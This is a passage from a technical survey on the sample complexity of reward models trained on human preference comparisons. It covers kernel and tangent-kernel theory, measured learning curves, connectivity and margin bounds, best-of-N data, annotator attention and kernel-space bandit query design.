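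The 2024 theorem also relies on unrealistic assumptions. It requires most of the network's weights to be zero. In the example, the number of nonzero weights grows only as n^(1/3) times a logarithm, while real reward models have far more weights than labels. The theorem also assumes that training comes close to the lowest possible loss, and neither theorem shows that gradient descent achieves this.

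A well-tuned kernel estimate attains this exponent for squared loss, and no estimator has a better one in the worst case. If networks learn from fewer labels than kernels do, real rewards must be easier to learn than the worst case in some way that networks can exploit.

### Wide networks as kernels

Some networks behave almost exactly like kernel estimates. Write f(x; w) for the reward that a network with weights w assigns to an answer x, and w₀ for the weights before training. As long as the weights stay close to w₀,

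f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ⟨∇f(x; w₀), w − w₀⟩,

where the gradient is taken with respect to the weights. Apart from the fixed first term, this is a linear reward whose features are the entries of the gradient. The corresponding kernel,

k(a, b) = ⟨∇f(a; w₀), ∇f(b; w₀)⟩,

is the neural tangent kernel. In a very wide network with suitably scaled starting weights, each weight has to move only a little to fit the data, so the gradients hardly change during training. Fitting comparisons by gradient descent is then close to kernel logistic regression with the difference kernel of k, and early stopping does the work of the norm penalty.

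The approximation fails when the weights move far enough to change the gradients. With the logistic loss this can happen even in a wide network, because the weights keep growing if some reward function ranks every training pair correctly and training never stops. More importantly, the tangent kernel depends on the architecture and the starting weights but not on the labels, so a network for which the approximation holds never learns which features matter to the labelers.

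### A bound without a complexity measure

The same gradients appear in a bound that doesn't require the network to stay near its starting point. Zhu and colleagues' bound for nonlinear rewards has an error term that does not shrink as n grows. *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removes that term under additional smoothness assumptions.

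The stubborn term involves the second derivatives of the reward, each multiplied by the noise in one label. Zhu and colleagues bounded it by a constant. Chen and colleagues use the fact that the noise averages zero, so most of the term cancels, and what is left depends on the estimation error itself. If x is the error in the weights, measured in a norm that the gradients define, they arrive at an inequality of the form

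a₂x² − a₁x + a₀ ≥ 0, with a₀ of order √(d/n),

where d is now the number of weights. The error must therefore lie below the smaller root of the quadratic, which is about a₀/a₁ for large n, or above the larger one. A limit on the size of the weights rules out the second possibility. The error then shrinks as √(d/n).

The bound needs no separate measure of how complex the class of rewards is, such as a covering number. But the number of weights appears in its place, and two other assumptions limit its use. The true reward must be one that the network can represent. And the matrix

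(1/n) Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ,

where gᵢ is the gradient of the reward difference in comparison i, must have a smallest eigenvalue above zero. Chen and colleagues point out that the bound is otherwise empty.

For language models it is always empty. A sum of n such terms has rank at most n, so a reward model with 600 million weights would need at least 600 million comparisons for the sum to have full rank. Even that would not be enough for a standard transformer, because doubling the weights that produce its attention queries and halving those that produce its keys leaves every output unchanged. The gradients are therefore zero in that direction for any dataset.

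The result fits small models better. Chen and colleagues tested a reward network with 84 weights on a simulated running robot. After 100 comparisons, the network ranked 73% of pairs correctly. Adding 50 random samples raised its accuracy to 77%, while adding 50 chosen to increase the smallest eigenvalue raised it to 96%.

### What feature learning can gain

Theorists study rewards that depend on a single unknown direction to see how much a network gains by learning features. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) assumes that inputs x are Gaussian in d dimensions and that the reward is a polynomial in u = ⟨θ, x⟩, where θ is the unknown direction. The labels are numerical scores with bounded noise rather than comparisons.

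Take the reward

r = −(u⁴ − 6u² + 3),

which peaks at u = √3 and u = −√3. Since polynomials of the same degree share one eigenvalue of the Gaussian kernel, a fit with that kernel has to resolve all those of degree four in d variables. With d = 768 there are about 15 billion of them.

A network can instead turn the weights of its first layer towards θ. How soon it finds θ depends on the lowest-degree signal in the labels. The polynomial in this example is the fourth Hermite polynomial with its sign reversed. Hermite polynomials are orthogonal under the Gaussian distribution, so r has no correlation with any polynomial of degree three or less. A method that uses only correlations between scores and inputs therefore starts with a very weak signal and needs on the order of d³ samples, or 450 million.

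Higuchi and colleagues weight each sample by e^(y/T), where y is its score and T is a temperature. The weighted score is

y·e^(y/T) = y + y²/T + …,

and the square of the reward does correlate with a polynomial of degree two. A constant fraction of the neurons then find the direction after a number of samples of order d, up to logarithms and a factor that grows as T² in this example. The temperature must stay above some constant that doesn't depend on d. A lower temperature early in training would concentrate the fit on a few high-scoring samples before the network has found the direction.

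These counts leave out constants, so 768, 450 million and 15 billion don't predict how many labels each method needs. But a better choice of penalty could not produce differences nearly this large. Once the first layer has found the direction, Higuchi and colleagues fit the output layer by weighted ridge regression on fresh samples. The part of the policy's loss due to the finite number of these samples shrinks as n^(−1/4). The exponent doesn't depend on d, though the constants may.

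The method doesn't carry over directly to pairwise preferences. A comparison label takes only two values, so weighting by any function of the label can't produce the squared term. The logistic curve may have a similar effect, because the chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent is a nonlinear function of the reward. Higuchi and colleagues do not analyse that case.

### Measured learning curves

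A learning curve plots a reward model's performance against the number of comparisons used to train it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and its effect on downstream behaviour. Three recent studies differ in which of these they measure, so their curves are hard to compare.

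Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, measured the Bradley-Terry loss, which penalizes poor calibration as well as wrong rankings. They built 15 million pairs from votes on answers at the question-and-answer site StackExchange, and trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on them, using each pair once. The shape of the curve depended on the kind of test:

- On three sets of answers with planted errors or other hidden flaws, the loss fell as a power law for models of every size.
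- On six sets with verifiable answers, such as mathematics and code, the 72-billion model improved steadily. The 1.5-billion model improved on none of them, and the 7-billion model got worse on some of the harder ones as the data grew.
- On three sets of more subjective preferences, from the public, trained annotators and GPT-4, the loss soon levelled off or even rose.

Wang and colleagues found that performance on the subjective sets levelled off at around 3 million pairs. They suspect that differences in style explain part of this. Early in training, the model was right on 82% of the pairs in which people preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% of those in which they preferred the shorter one. Nearly all the later improvement came from the second group. The model became less biased towards length, while some judges continued to favour long answers. When Wang and colleagues corrected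 for style, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one, but more data still didn't help.

The 72-billion-parameter model's training loss also dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million pairs. A smooth curve fitted to the first 12 million pairs would not have predicted the drop.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) reports average scores on reward-model benchmarks, which mostly test whether the model picks the better answer. In experiments with an early version of the dataset, which had 16 million preference pairs, adding 12 million uncurated pairs brought no improvement over the starting model. With pairs that people and language models had checked, the score kept rising as the data grew. About 290,000 curated pairs, or 1.8% of the 16 million, were enough for a model with 8 billion parameters to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion.

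The third study, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), measures how much a policy gains from the reward model. It used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as a stand-in for human judgement, and trained smaller models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by the large model. For each new prompt, the small model picked the answer it rated highest from up to 8,192 candidates, and the large model scored that answer. The study computed the average gain for each number of candidates and recorded the highest.

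They fitted curves of the form a + b·g(n) to these gains. For the smallest model with noiseless labels, g(n) = √(log n) explained 99.2% of the variance, log n explained 99.0%, √n explained 80%, and n explained 57%. On the √(log n) curve, doubling the data from 600 to 1,200 comparisons gives 13% of the total improvement from 600 to 300,000, and doubling it from 150,000 to 300,000 gives 10%.

| Study | Comparisons | Parameters | Measure | Where the curve flattens |
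|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Up to 15 million, from forum votes | 1.5 to 72 billion | Loss | Around 3 million on subjective tests; no plateau on tests with planted flaws |
| Liu and colleagues | Up to 16 million, in the data-scaling test | 8 billion, in the final run | Benchmark score | At once for uncurated pairs; no plateau for curated ones |
| Aouad and colleagues | 600 to 300,000, from a larger reward model | 0.6 to 4 billion | True reward of the chosen answer | Gradual slowdown, no plateau |

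Published exponents for reward-model loss against the number of preference pairs are hard to find. Aouad and colleagues note that a 2023 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton varied the amount of preference data but found no clean law for it. Aouad and colleagues' own formula uses √(log n), which grows more slowly than any power of n, so it has no exponent to compare with the theory.

Aouad and colleagues derive that formula from a model in which every response has an independent Gaussian reward. Among m such rewards, the largest exceeds the average by about √(2 log m) standard deviations. Since n comparisons involve at most 2n responses, a policy can't gain more than about √(2 log 2n) standard deviations from them, and less if only some of the responses suit the prompt. In this model, labels provide no information about responses outside the dataset. But the experiment tested the reward models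 on entirely new prompts and answers, so they must have generalized from similar text. The good fit therefore supports the formula more than the explanation behind it.

The experiment also doesn't rule out a power law. The theory in this section predicts that the gain approaches a ceiling, with a shortfall proportional to n^(−γ) for some exponent γ. Aouad and colleagues compared their formula with √n and n, which grow without limit, but not with such a power law. If γ is small, n^(−γ) is close to 1 − γ log n over a limited range, so a slow power law would look much like the logarithmic curve. That curve fitted almost as well as their formula, and with noisy labels it fitted the smallest model slightly better than the square-root version.

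### Whether a worst-case exponent should predict the curve

Useful reward models are trained on a few hundred thousand comparisons, even though learning from text would be infeasible at the worst-case rate. With a 768-dimensional embedding and a reward with two derivatives, the minimax exponent for the squared error is 4/772, so halving the error takes 2^193, or about 10^58, times as many labels. That rate is correct for a reward that varies independently in every part of the 768-dimensional space. Human preferences are presumably much simpler than that once a pretrained model has represented the text.

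Pretraining may place most text near a low-dimensional surface, which improves the exponent. For instance, a squared error that fell as n^(−1/2) would match the worst case for a reward with two derivatives in only four dimensions. Pretraining may also make the reward close to linear in the features, so that the squared error falls as 1/n until the remaining nonlinearity dominates. Or it may supply a tangent kernel whose leading eigenfunctions already resemble what people care about.

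The measurements suggest that pretraining has a large effect. A worst-case exponent depends on the smoothness of the reward and the dimension of the input, but Wang and colleagues got different slopes from the same pairs when they changed the base model. Liu and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models on the same 26 million pairs. The one built on Llama 3.1 averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, and the one built on Qwen3 averaged 79.3. That 6.5-point difference is larger than the 4.1 points gained by increasing the Qwen3 model from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

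Earlier training on preferences can also replace some human labels. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on about 7,000 human comparisons, with and without prior training on the forum votes. The prior training raised its accuracy on a reasoning test from 88.0% to 96.4%, slightly above the 95.9% it reached with 800,000 comparisons and no forum votes. On preferences from the public, accuracy rose only from 63.3% to 64.9%, below the 66.2% it reached with the larger dataset. The number of labels saved by the forum votes therefore depends heavily on what the reward model has to judge.

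Fitted curves for other tasks show a similar dependence. *Principled Synthetic Data Enables the First Scaling Laws for LLMs in Recommendation* (2026) reports fits of the form L + A·T^(−c) to the loss of language models after further training on T tokens. On general text the curve was nearly flat from the start, because the model had already learned most of what it could from such text during pretraining. On records of users' behaviour, larger models had larger exponents c but nearly the same floor L. These losses measure prediction of text rather than rewards, but they show that an exponent can depend on what a model has already learned as well as on how hard the task is.

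Measured curves can also flatten for reasons that the exponent doesn't cover. In the noisy version of the experiment by Aouad and colleagues, 33.6% of labels differed from the noiseless ones, so even a perfect reward model would score only about 66% on held-out labels with the same noise. The plateau on subjective tests in *WorldPM* probably has another cause, since the forum voters and the test judges may want different things. The theorems don't account for such a mismatch because they assume a single reward function behind the training labels and the test.

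Ranking accuracy also improves more slowly than squared error. If the squared error is ε, the learned reward differences are typically off by about √ε, so the model misranks mainly pairs whose true gap is smaller than that. If the true gaps are spread smoothly from zero upwards, the share of misranked pairs is proportional to √ε. Even if the squared error falls as 1/n with n labels, going from 90% to 95% of pairs ranked correctly takes four times as many labels.

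A pilot learning curve, measured with the intended base model on pairs like those it will have to judge, is therefore a better guide to how much data to collect than β and d. The effective dimension of the pretrained model's tangent kernel might add useful information. But it doesn't account for features the network learns during training, and it can't reveal a mismatch between the labellers and the people the reward is supposed to represent.

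## How the choice and quality of comparisons change the number needed

Reward models trained on equal numbers of labels can perform quite differently. Pukdee and colleagues trained the same kind of reward model on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets. On a shared test set, the four models ranked between 74% and 82% of pairs correctly. Their theory explains such differences by the margin of a test pair, which is the size of its true reward gap, and by connectivity, which measures how tightly the training pairs constrain the rewards on the test pairs.

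### The accuracy bound

As before, D is the true reward gap of a pair and D̂ is the learned one. If the error |D̂ − D| is smaller than the margin |D|, the two gaps have the same sign and the learned reward ranks the pair correctly. An error of 0.5 can reverse the ranking of a pair with a margin of 0.3, but not one with a margin of 1.

To define connectivity, take any two candidate rewards f and g, and average the squared difference between their gaps, (D_f − D_g)², over the training pairs and over the test pairs. Connectivity is the smallest possible ratio of these averages:

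κ = inf over f, g of (average over training pairs) / (average over test pairs).

At κ = 0.01, two rewards that nearly agree on the training pairs can differ a hundred times as much, in squared terms, on the test pairs. If both sets of pairs come from the same distribution, κ is 1. Enlarging the class of candidate rewards can lower κ but cannot raise it, because the infimum is then taken over more candidates.

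The accuracy bound follows in a few lines. Pick any threshold k > 0. The learned reward can misrank a test pair only if the margin is below k or the error is at least k. By Markov's inequality, the error is at least k on at most a share E_test/k² of the pairs, where E_test is the mean squared error on test pairs. Setting f to the learned reward and g to the true one in the definition of κ gives E_test ≤ E_train/κ. Hence

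accuracy ≥ P(|D| ≥ k) − E_train/(κk²),

and one may choose the k that makes the right side largest. The share of pairs with margins below k plays a similar role to the near-ties in Luo and colleagues' margin condition.

For E_train, Pukdee and colleagues use the general argument that gives a rate of n^(−1/2), multiplied by a curvature factor. Where a faster rate is available, it can replace theirs without changing the rest of the proof. Suppose that E_train is 0.01 and that the margins are spread evenly between zero and some largest value:

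| Largest margin | Connectivity κ | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 74% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 45% |
| 4 | 1 | 84% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 65% |

A guarantee of 45% accuracy is not useful, since guessing gets half the pairs right. The bound is pessimistic because a given mean squared error could fall entirely on the closest pairs, where it reverses the most rankings. The table overstates the benefit of large margins because it holds E_train fixed at 0.01. Larger reward gaps also raise the curvature factor, so keeping E_train at that level may take more labels.

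### Connectivity for lists and linear rewards

For a list of d separate rewards, let v be the difference between two candidates, shifted to average zero. The average over training pairs is vᵀSv, where S is the Laplacian of the comparison graph. If each test pair consists of two independent, uniform draws from the list, the average over test pairs is 2‖v‖²/d. The smallest ratio is therefore

κ = dλ₂/2,

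where λ₂ is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of S on a connected graph. (Pukdee and colleagues divide by the variance of v here, which doubles the result.)

For 100 answers, κ is about 1 if labellers compare all pairs equally often and about 0.0005 if they compare only neighbours in a chain. Taken literally, the bound implies that the chain needs about 2,000 times as many labels, while the conjectured error rate for lists implies about 34 times as many. The bound overstates the difference because it assumes that all the training error lies in the direction that the data determine worst.

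For linear rewards, write Σ_train and Σ_test for the averages of zzᵀ over training and test pairs, where z is the feature difference of a pair. Then κ is the smallest eigenvalue of

Σ_test^(−1/2) Σ_train Σ_test^(−1/2).

Zhu and colleagues' bound controls the error on the compared pairs, and κ converts this into a bound on the error on the test pairs. Suppose the features are tone and factual accuracy, which vary independently. If differences in tone have the same variance in the training pairs as in the test pairs, but differences in accuracy have only a hundredth of the variance they have in the test pairs, κ is 0.01. Because κ depends only on the pairs, a developer can estimate it before paying for any labels.

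### Four datasets of equal size

Pukdee and colleagues first checked the theory in simulations with 16 items. Spacing the true rewards evenly, without changing their order, raised accuracy, especially when there were few comparisons. They then varied how often high-scoring items appeared in the comparisons. Heavily favouring these items cut connectivity by a factor of several hundred compared with uniform sampling. Accuracy was reliably low when connectivity was low, but high connectivity didn't guarantee high accuracy. Choosing pairs to maximize connectivity helped only when the margins were already large.

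The test on real data used a linear reward trained on frozen embeddings from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model. The test pairs came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions, and an existing reward model of the same size supplied the correct answers.

| Training data (10,000 pairs each) | Average margin | Connectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 0.00033 | 74.0% |
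| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.00009 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 0.00151 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 0.00090 | 82.2% |

SHP had the smallest margins but performed better than the two datasets that emphasize safety, which is consistent with their much lower connectivity. UltraFeedback had lower connectivity than SHP but larger margins, and it performed best. The pattern is imperfect, since PKU-SafeRLHF had a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity and performed no worse.

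Four datasets is a small sample, and the margins in the table come from the learned rewards because the true rewards are unknown. The connectivity figures also look too low. UltraFeedback's training pairs should have a connectivity near 1 with its own test pairs, but the reported figure is 0.0009. It is hard to estimate a smallest eigenvalue in thousands of dimensions from 10,000 pairs, so the ordering of the datasets is probably more informative than the values themselves.

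### When no reward fits the choices

Both quantities assume that a true reward exists. Suppose instead that people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each time by 60 to 40. If labellers compare the three pairs equally often, the closest Bradley-Terry model gives all three answers the same reward and predicts an even split for each pair, which is ten percentage points off however many labels are collected.

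Pukdee and colleagues give a condition under which the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly. For each prompt, let the preferred answer come from a distribution p₊ and the rejected one, independently, from p₋. The odds that y beats y' are then

p₊(y)p₋(y') / [p₊(y')p₋(y)],

which is the Bradley-Terry formula with reward log(p₊/p₋). Conversely, data of this form can reproduce any Bradley-Terry preferences. A developer who writes each preferred answer by editing the rejected one breaks the independence, and the model may then fit badly.

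When the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, the fit converges to the closest Bradley-Terry model in KL divergence. To show this, Pukdee and colleagues simulated choices from a known reward and then added cycles. They made a beat b, b beat c and c beat a slightly more often, by the same amount each time, so each answer's total wins stayed the same. The best-fitting reward depends only on these totals, given which pairs labellers compare, so it did not change.

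| Comparisons | Reward error, without and with cycles | Error in choice probabilities, without and with cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.24 and 0.25 | 6.9 and 10.2 points |
| 8,192 | 0.15 and 0.15 | 4.3 and 8.1 points |
| 131,072 | 0.10 and 0.07 | 2.8 and 6.6 points |

The reward error is the root-mean-square distance from the original reward. It shrinks about equally with and without cycles, but the choice probabilities remain much less accurate with cycles. A theorem about convergence to the best-fitting reward can therefore hold for a model that still predicts people's choices poorly.

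### Best-of-N selection

Many developers have a model write N answers to a prompt and a judge pick the best, instead of asking people to compare two arbitrary answers. They then pair the best answer with either the worst or a random one of the others. When N = 2, this is an ordinary comparison.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, worked out which reward such pairs teach. The mathematics is simplest if the rejected answer is a fresh draw from the model, because the two answers are then independent and the Bradley-Terry model holds. Let u be the share of the model's answers that are worse than y. For y to win, the other N − 1 answers must all be worse. If no single answer is common, y is therefore about N·u^(N−1) times as likely to be the preferred answer as to be the rejected one. The reward gap between answers at quantiles u and v is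 about

(N − 1) log(u/v).

The learned reward ranks answers in the same order as the judge, but its scale depends on N. The gap in learned reward between an answer at the 90th percentile and the median answer is 0.59 for N = 2 and 8.8 for N = 16.

Larger margins make ranking easier, but the data then contain few comparisons between ordinary answers. If a pair consists of the best of N candidates and another of the same N, both are below the median of all possible answers only when all N are. That happens for one pair in four at N = 2 and one in 65,536 at N = 16.

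Pukdee and colleagues describe this drawback as an exponential loss of connectivity. Their theorem is consistent with such a loss but doesn't prove it, because the upper bound on κ includes a term that doesn't shrink with N. In the simplified setting, κ never falls below ½ when the two answers in each test pair are drawn independently from the model. If h is the difference between two candidate rewards, the squared difference in h between paired answers averages twice the variance of h over test pairs. Over training pairs it averages at least the variance, since the rejected answer is still an ordinary draw from the model.

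The curvature factor probably adds more to the number of comparisons needed. A mediocre answer and a terrible one both lose to nearly every best-of-16 winner, so the labels provide little information about which of the two is better. Pairing the best answer with the worst is riskier for connectivity, because at large N the data may contain almost only very good and very bad answers.

In simulations, large N gave higher accuracy when there were few comparisons, but with 131,072 comparisons, N = 2 was up to ten percentage points more accurate than N = 8. On prompts from UltraFeedback, with a reward model as the judge, 2,048 pairs at N = 16 were as good as 8,192 pairs at N = 2. There, small N caught up with large N given more pairs but did not overtake it.

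Using a quarter of the pairs reduces labelling effort only if a person can pick the best of 16 answers in less time than four ordinary comparisons take. Finding the best of N answers in a knockout tournament takes N − 1 comparisons, not the log₂N given by Pukdee and colleagues, which is the number of rounds. At N = 16, 2,048 pairs would therefore need 30,720 judgements. The larger N also requires twice as many generated answers.

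The gap formula also suggests which answers to generate. The margin between two answers grows with the share of the model's answers that fall between them. Pukdee and colleagues varied which answers they sampled on PKU-SafeRLHF, where the test is to separate harmful answers from acceptable ones. Accuracy rose when they oversampled low-scoring answers and fell when they oversampled high-scoring ones.

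### Inattentive annotators

A label can also carry little information because the person who gave it missed the difference. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models the chance of choosing the better answer as

σ(η + βD).

Here D is the reward gap that the labeller would see after careful thought, β ≥ 0 is how much attention the labeller gives to that gap, and η is a default tendency, such as a liking for long answers. A near-even split may mean that the answers are about equally good, or that one contains a serious error that few people notice.

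When two answers differ in reward by D = 1 and labellers have no default tendency to favour either, 73% of labellers with full attention (β = 1) choose the better answer. With β = 0.1, only 52.5% do, the same share as with full attention and a gap of 0.1. Xing's lower bound implies that developers who know D and β need at least 4 labels when β = 1, and at least 324 when β = 0.1, to identify the better answer at least 95% of the time, whatever method they use. When βD is small, this minimum grows as 1/(β²D²), so halving the attention quadruples it.

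If attention is the same for every pair and there are no default tendencies, the fit recovers the true reward multiplied by β, which preserves the ranking. Uneven attention can change the ranking. In Xing's example, the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. A gets 60% of the votes against B and 60% against C, while B gets 88% against C because the difference between B and C is easy to see. If labellers compare all pairs equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit orders the answers by their average share of the votes. A wins both of its comparisons, but its average share is 60% and B's is 64%, so the fit puts B first.

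More labels of the same kind would only reinforce this mistake. In the example, following the majority choice would give the right order, but default tendencies can also make the majority wrong. Xing proves that if both η and β can vary from pair to pair, any reward fits the choice probabilities for some values of η. Telling these explanations apart requires other evidence, perhaps response times, or a procedure that makes people examine the options more carefully.

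Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in 15,001 decisive votes on 74 pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in log-odds, against 2.5% expected from sampling noise alone (p = 0.008). After a correction for noise, the best single reward per model lost only about 0.0013 bits per comparison, so the Bradley-Terry model describes these totals well. The excess of cycles over noise was largest for coding prompts, where checking an answer takes more effort. But the votes pool many prompts and voters, which can create cycles even if everyone is fully attentive.

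### Noise that varies by item

Even attentive people agree more about some answers than others. The reward model in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* allows for this by giving each answer a standard deviation as well as a mean reward. Comparisons alone can't determine both. For example, a 60/40 split between two answers fits a difference in means of 0.36 if both standard deviations are 1, and a difference of 1 if both are 2.8.

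Choice probabilities stay the same if every mean and standard deviation is multiplied by the same constant, or if a constant is added to every mean. A convention could fix both the scale and the level, as it does for the level of a Bradley-Terry reward. Estimating the means and standard deviations is harder when each answer appears in only one comparison, because each comparison then gives information about a single choice probability that depends on two means and two standard deviations. The model must infer the rest from similar texts.

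Anchor labels record whether an answer exceeds two fixed quality thresholds, τ₁ < τ₂. Let z₁ and z₂ be the standard normal quantiles of the shares of judgements that place it above each. Then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁.

With thresholds at 0 and 1, an answer that passes the first in 84% of judgements and the second in 50% has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. An answer that passes the first in 69% and the second in 50% has the same mean but a standard deviation of 2. Comparisons between these two answers would split evenly, so they wouldn't reveal the difference in standard deviation.

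In the experiments, the anchor labels came from thresholding the scores of an existing reward model or a language-model judge. A three-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref, a dataset with several human judgements per pair, with anchors from a language-model judge ranked 80.4% of pairs correctly on the benchmark RewardBench, compared with 71.7% for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, the anchored model did slightly worse, at 58.2% against 59.3%. Using half of the anchor labels kept most of the gain on RewardBench.

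These results don't show that the method measures human disagreement, because the judge gives each answer one score, not a spread of opinions. The anchored model also gets supervision from a capable judge that the ordinary model doesn't get, which could explain some or all of the gain.

### If numerical scores are available

Some developers turn numerical scores into pairs before training. Lee and colleagues studied when this helps by comparing a pointwise fit, which predicts each score, with a pairwise fit, which predicts differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Both use squared loss.

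In their model, a score is the sum of a learnable reward, an arbitrary offset for the prompt, and noise. The offset cancels in every difference, but it can bias the pointwise fit in a way that no amount of data removes. For example, if easy prompts get higher scores and also attract longer answers, the pointwise fit may learn to reward length.

For a finite list of candidate rewards, the bounds are better for pairwise than for pointwise feedback. The pointwise bound includes a term that the pairwise bound lacks, equal to twice the smallest mean squared error that any candidate can reach. Offsets may account for all of that error.

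For linear rewards, neither method is always better, because taking differences removes a shared offset but also discards information. Suppose an answer's only feature is 1 for 99% of answers and 2 for the rest, and the reward is θ times the feature. Every score gives information about θ, but a difference does only if the two answers' features differ. Even with many answers per prompt, the pairwise fit needs about 100 times as many scores to estimate θ equally well. If every score also includes an offset of 0.5, however, the pointwise estimate of θ is off by 0.49 with any amount of data, while the pairwise estimate is unaffected.

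The general bounds show the same tradeoff between bias and variance. With N scores of noise variance σ² and enough prompts, the main term of the pairwise error is of order σ²d_C/N, where d_C is the number of feature directions that vary within a prompt. Without offsets, a sharper analysis of the pointwise fit replaces d_C with a number that is never larger and can be much smaller. Offsets add bias terms to the pointwise bound. In simulations with 200 prompts and eight scores each, the pointwise fit had lower regret than the pairwise fit without offsets, but higher regret once the offsets were large enough.

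Lee and colleagues also fitted linear rewards to the internal representations of a three-billion-parameter language model, using scores from three existing reward models on 800 training prompts. The pairwise fit had clearly lower regret for all three once each prompt had at least 64 scored answers. At 512 answers per prompt, its regret was 10%, 13% and 24% lower.

These theorems concern numerical scores. Human choices never reveal a prompt's offset, so a reward fitted to them avoids the bias but has no absolute scores to reduce its variance. Lee and colleagues leave open whether the same tradeoff appears when developers convert scores into choices and fit a reward to those choices with the Bradley-Terry loss.

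## Choosing queries in advance when rewards and policies both lie in kernel spaces

A language model can generate far more answers than people can judge, so developers have to choose which questions to ask. Bhatia, Guo and Steinhardt (2023), in *Reward Learning as Doubly Nonparametric Bandits*, study a developer who picks all n queries before seeing any response. Each query is a whole policy, and the annotator returns its true reward plus Gaussian noise of variance τ², so their theorems concern numerical scores rather than comparisons between answers. In a bandit problem, the learner sees rewards only for the options it tries. This one is "doubly nonparametric" because both the unknown reward and the policy lie in kernel spaces.

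### The two spaces and the map between them

A known linear map M turns each policy π into an element of the reward space, and the reward of the policy is the inner product

F(π, r) = ⟨r, Mπ⟩.

For example, if π is a probability distribution over responses, M can map it to the average of the kernel functions k(·, y) over responses y drawn from π. By the reproducing property, F is then the policy's expected reward. The true reward r* has norm 1, and every available policy has norm at most 1. The excess risk is the true reward of the best available policy minus that of the chosen one.

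The analysis is simplest when the eigenfunctions of the two spaces line up and M multiplies direction j by a number νⱼ. Let aⱼ and bⱼ be the coordinates of the policy and the reward, scaled so that each list of squares adds up to at most 1. Then

F(π, r) = Σ √ζⱼ aⱼbⱼ, where ζⱼ = νⱼ²μ_π,ⱼ/μ_r,ⱼ,

and μ_π,ⱼ and μ_r,ⱼ are the eigenvalues of the policy and reward spaces. Direction j can add at most √ζⱼ to any policy's reward. Bhatia and colleagues assume that ζⱼ falls as j^(−β), where β is now a decay exponent and not the strength of a KL penalty.

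### The algorithm and its error

The algorithm queries a policy pointing along each of the J leading directions, n/J times per direction. It fits the reward to the scores by ridge regression with penalty λ, then picks the policy that maximizes the fitted reward.

Write wⱼ = √ζⱼbⱼ for the score that a noiseless annotator would give to the policy along direction j. The ridge estimate ŵⱼ is the average score multiplied by ζⱼ/(ζⱼ + λJ), or zero if the algorithm never queries that direction. The expected squared length of the error, ‖ŵ − w‖², is then at most

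max(λJ/4, ζ_(J+1)) + τ²J²/n.

The first term is squared bias, from shrinkage in the queried directions and from ignoring the rest. The second is variance. Each direction gets n/J scores, which leaves a variance of at most τ²J/n, and there are J directions. Setting J = n^(1/(β+2)) and λ = n^(−(β+1)/(β+2)) balances the terms, and the squared error falls as n^(−β/(β+2)). (The general bound that Bhatia and colleagues print is too loose to give this rate, but the separate bias and variance bounds in their proof do give it.)

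This rate is slower than the n^(−b/(b+1)) of ordinary kernel regression with eigenvalues j^(−b), where the variance is of order J/n. In ordinary regression, each data point gives information about all J directions at once, because each eigenfunction has an average square of 1. With a policy of norm 1, a fixed amount of signal is divided among the directions.

The excess risk caused by the error in ŵ depends on which policies are available. For any set of policies, the gap between the chosen policy and the best one is no larger than the total error in their values under ŵ, which is at most 2‖ŵ − w‖. This gives an excess risk bound of order n^(−β/(2(β+2))).

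If the policies fill the whole unit ball, the best policy points along w and the chosen one along ŵ. For small errors in direction, the excess risk is then roughly proportional to the square of the error, and it is at most ‖ŵ − w‖²/(2‖ŵ‖). Bhatia and colleagues conclude that the excess risk falls as n^(−β/(β+2)).

| β | Directions queried at n = 10,000 | Queries to halve the risk, unit ball | Queries to halve the risk, general policies |
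|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 28 | 13 times | 161 times |
| 2 | 10 | 4 times | 16 times |
| 6 | 3 | 2.5 times | 6.3 times |

The faster rate assumes that ‖ŵ‖ is constant, which is a problem when even the best policy gets little reward. Suppose the true reward function lies entirely along direction J + 1, which the algorithm never queries. The best policy gets a reward of √ζ_(J+1), or about n^(−β/(2(β+2))), and the chosen policy gets none. Such a reward function exists for every n, so the faster rate applies only to a fixed reward function as n grows. In the worst case over reward functions, this algorithm achieves only the slower rate, even on the unit ball.

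### How the size of each class affects the rate

Suppose the eigenvalues of the policy space fall as j^(−β_π), those of the reward space as j^(−β_r), and the map's contribution as j^(−β_M). Then

β = β_π + β_M − β_r.

Bhatia and colleagues define β_M by the decay of the map's singular values, but ζⱼ contains νⱼ², so β_M has to be the decay exponent of νⱼ².

Faster decay means a smaller class. A smaller policy class raises β and speeds up learning, as expected when there are fewer policies to search. For rewards, Bhatia and colleagues write that the rate improves as the class grows and that β_r increases. The formula supports the first claim but not the second, because a larger reward class has a smaller β_r, which gives a larger β.

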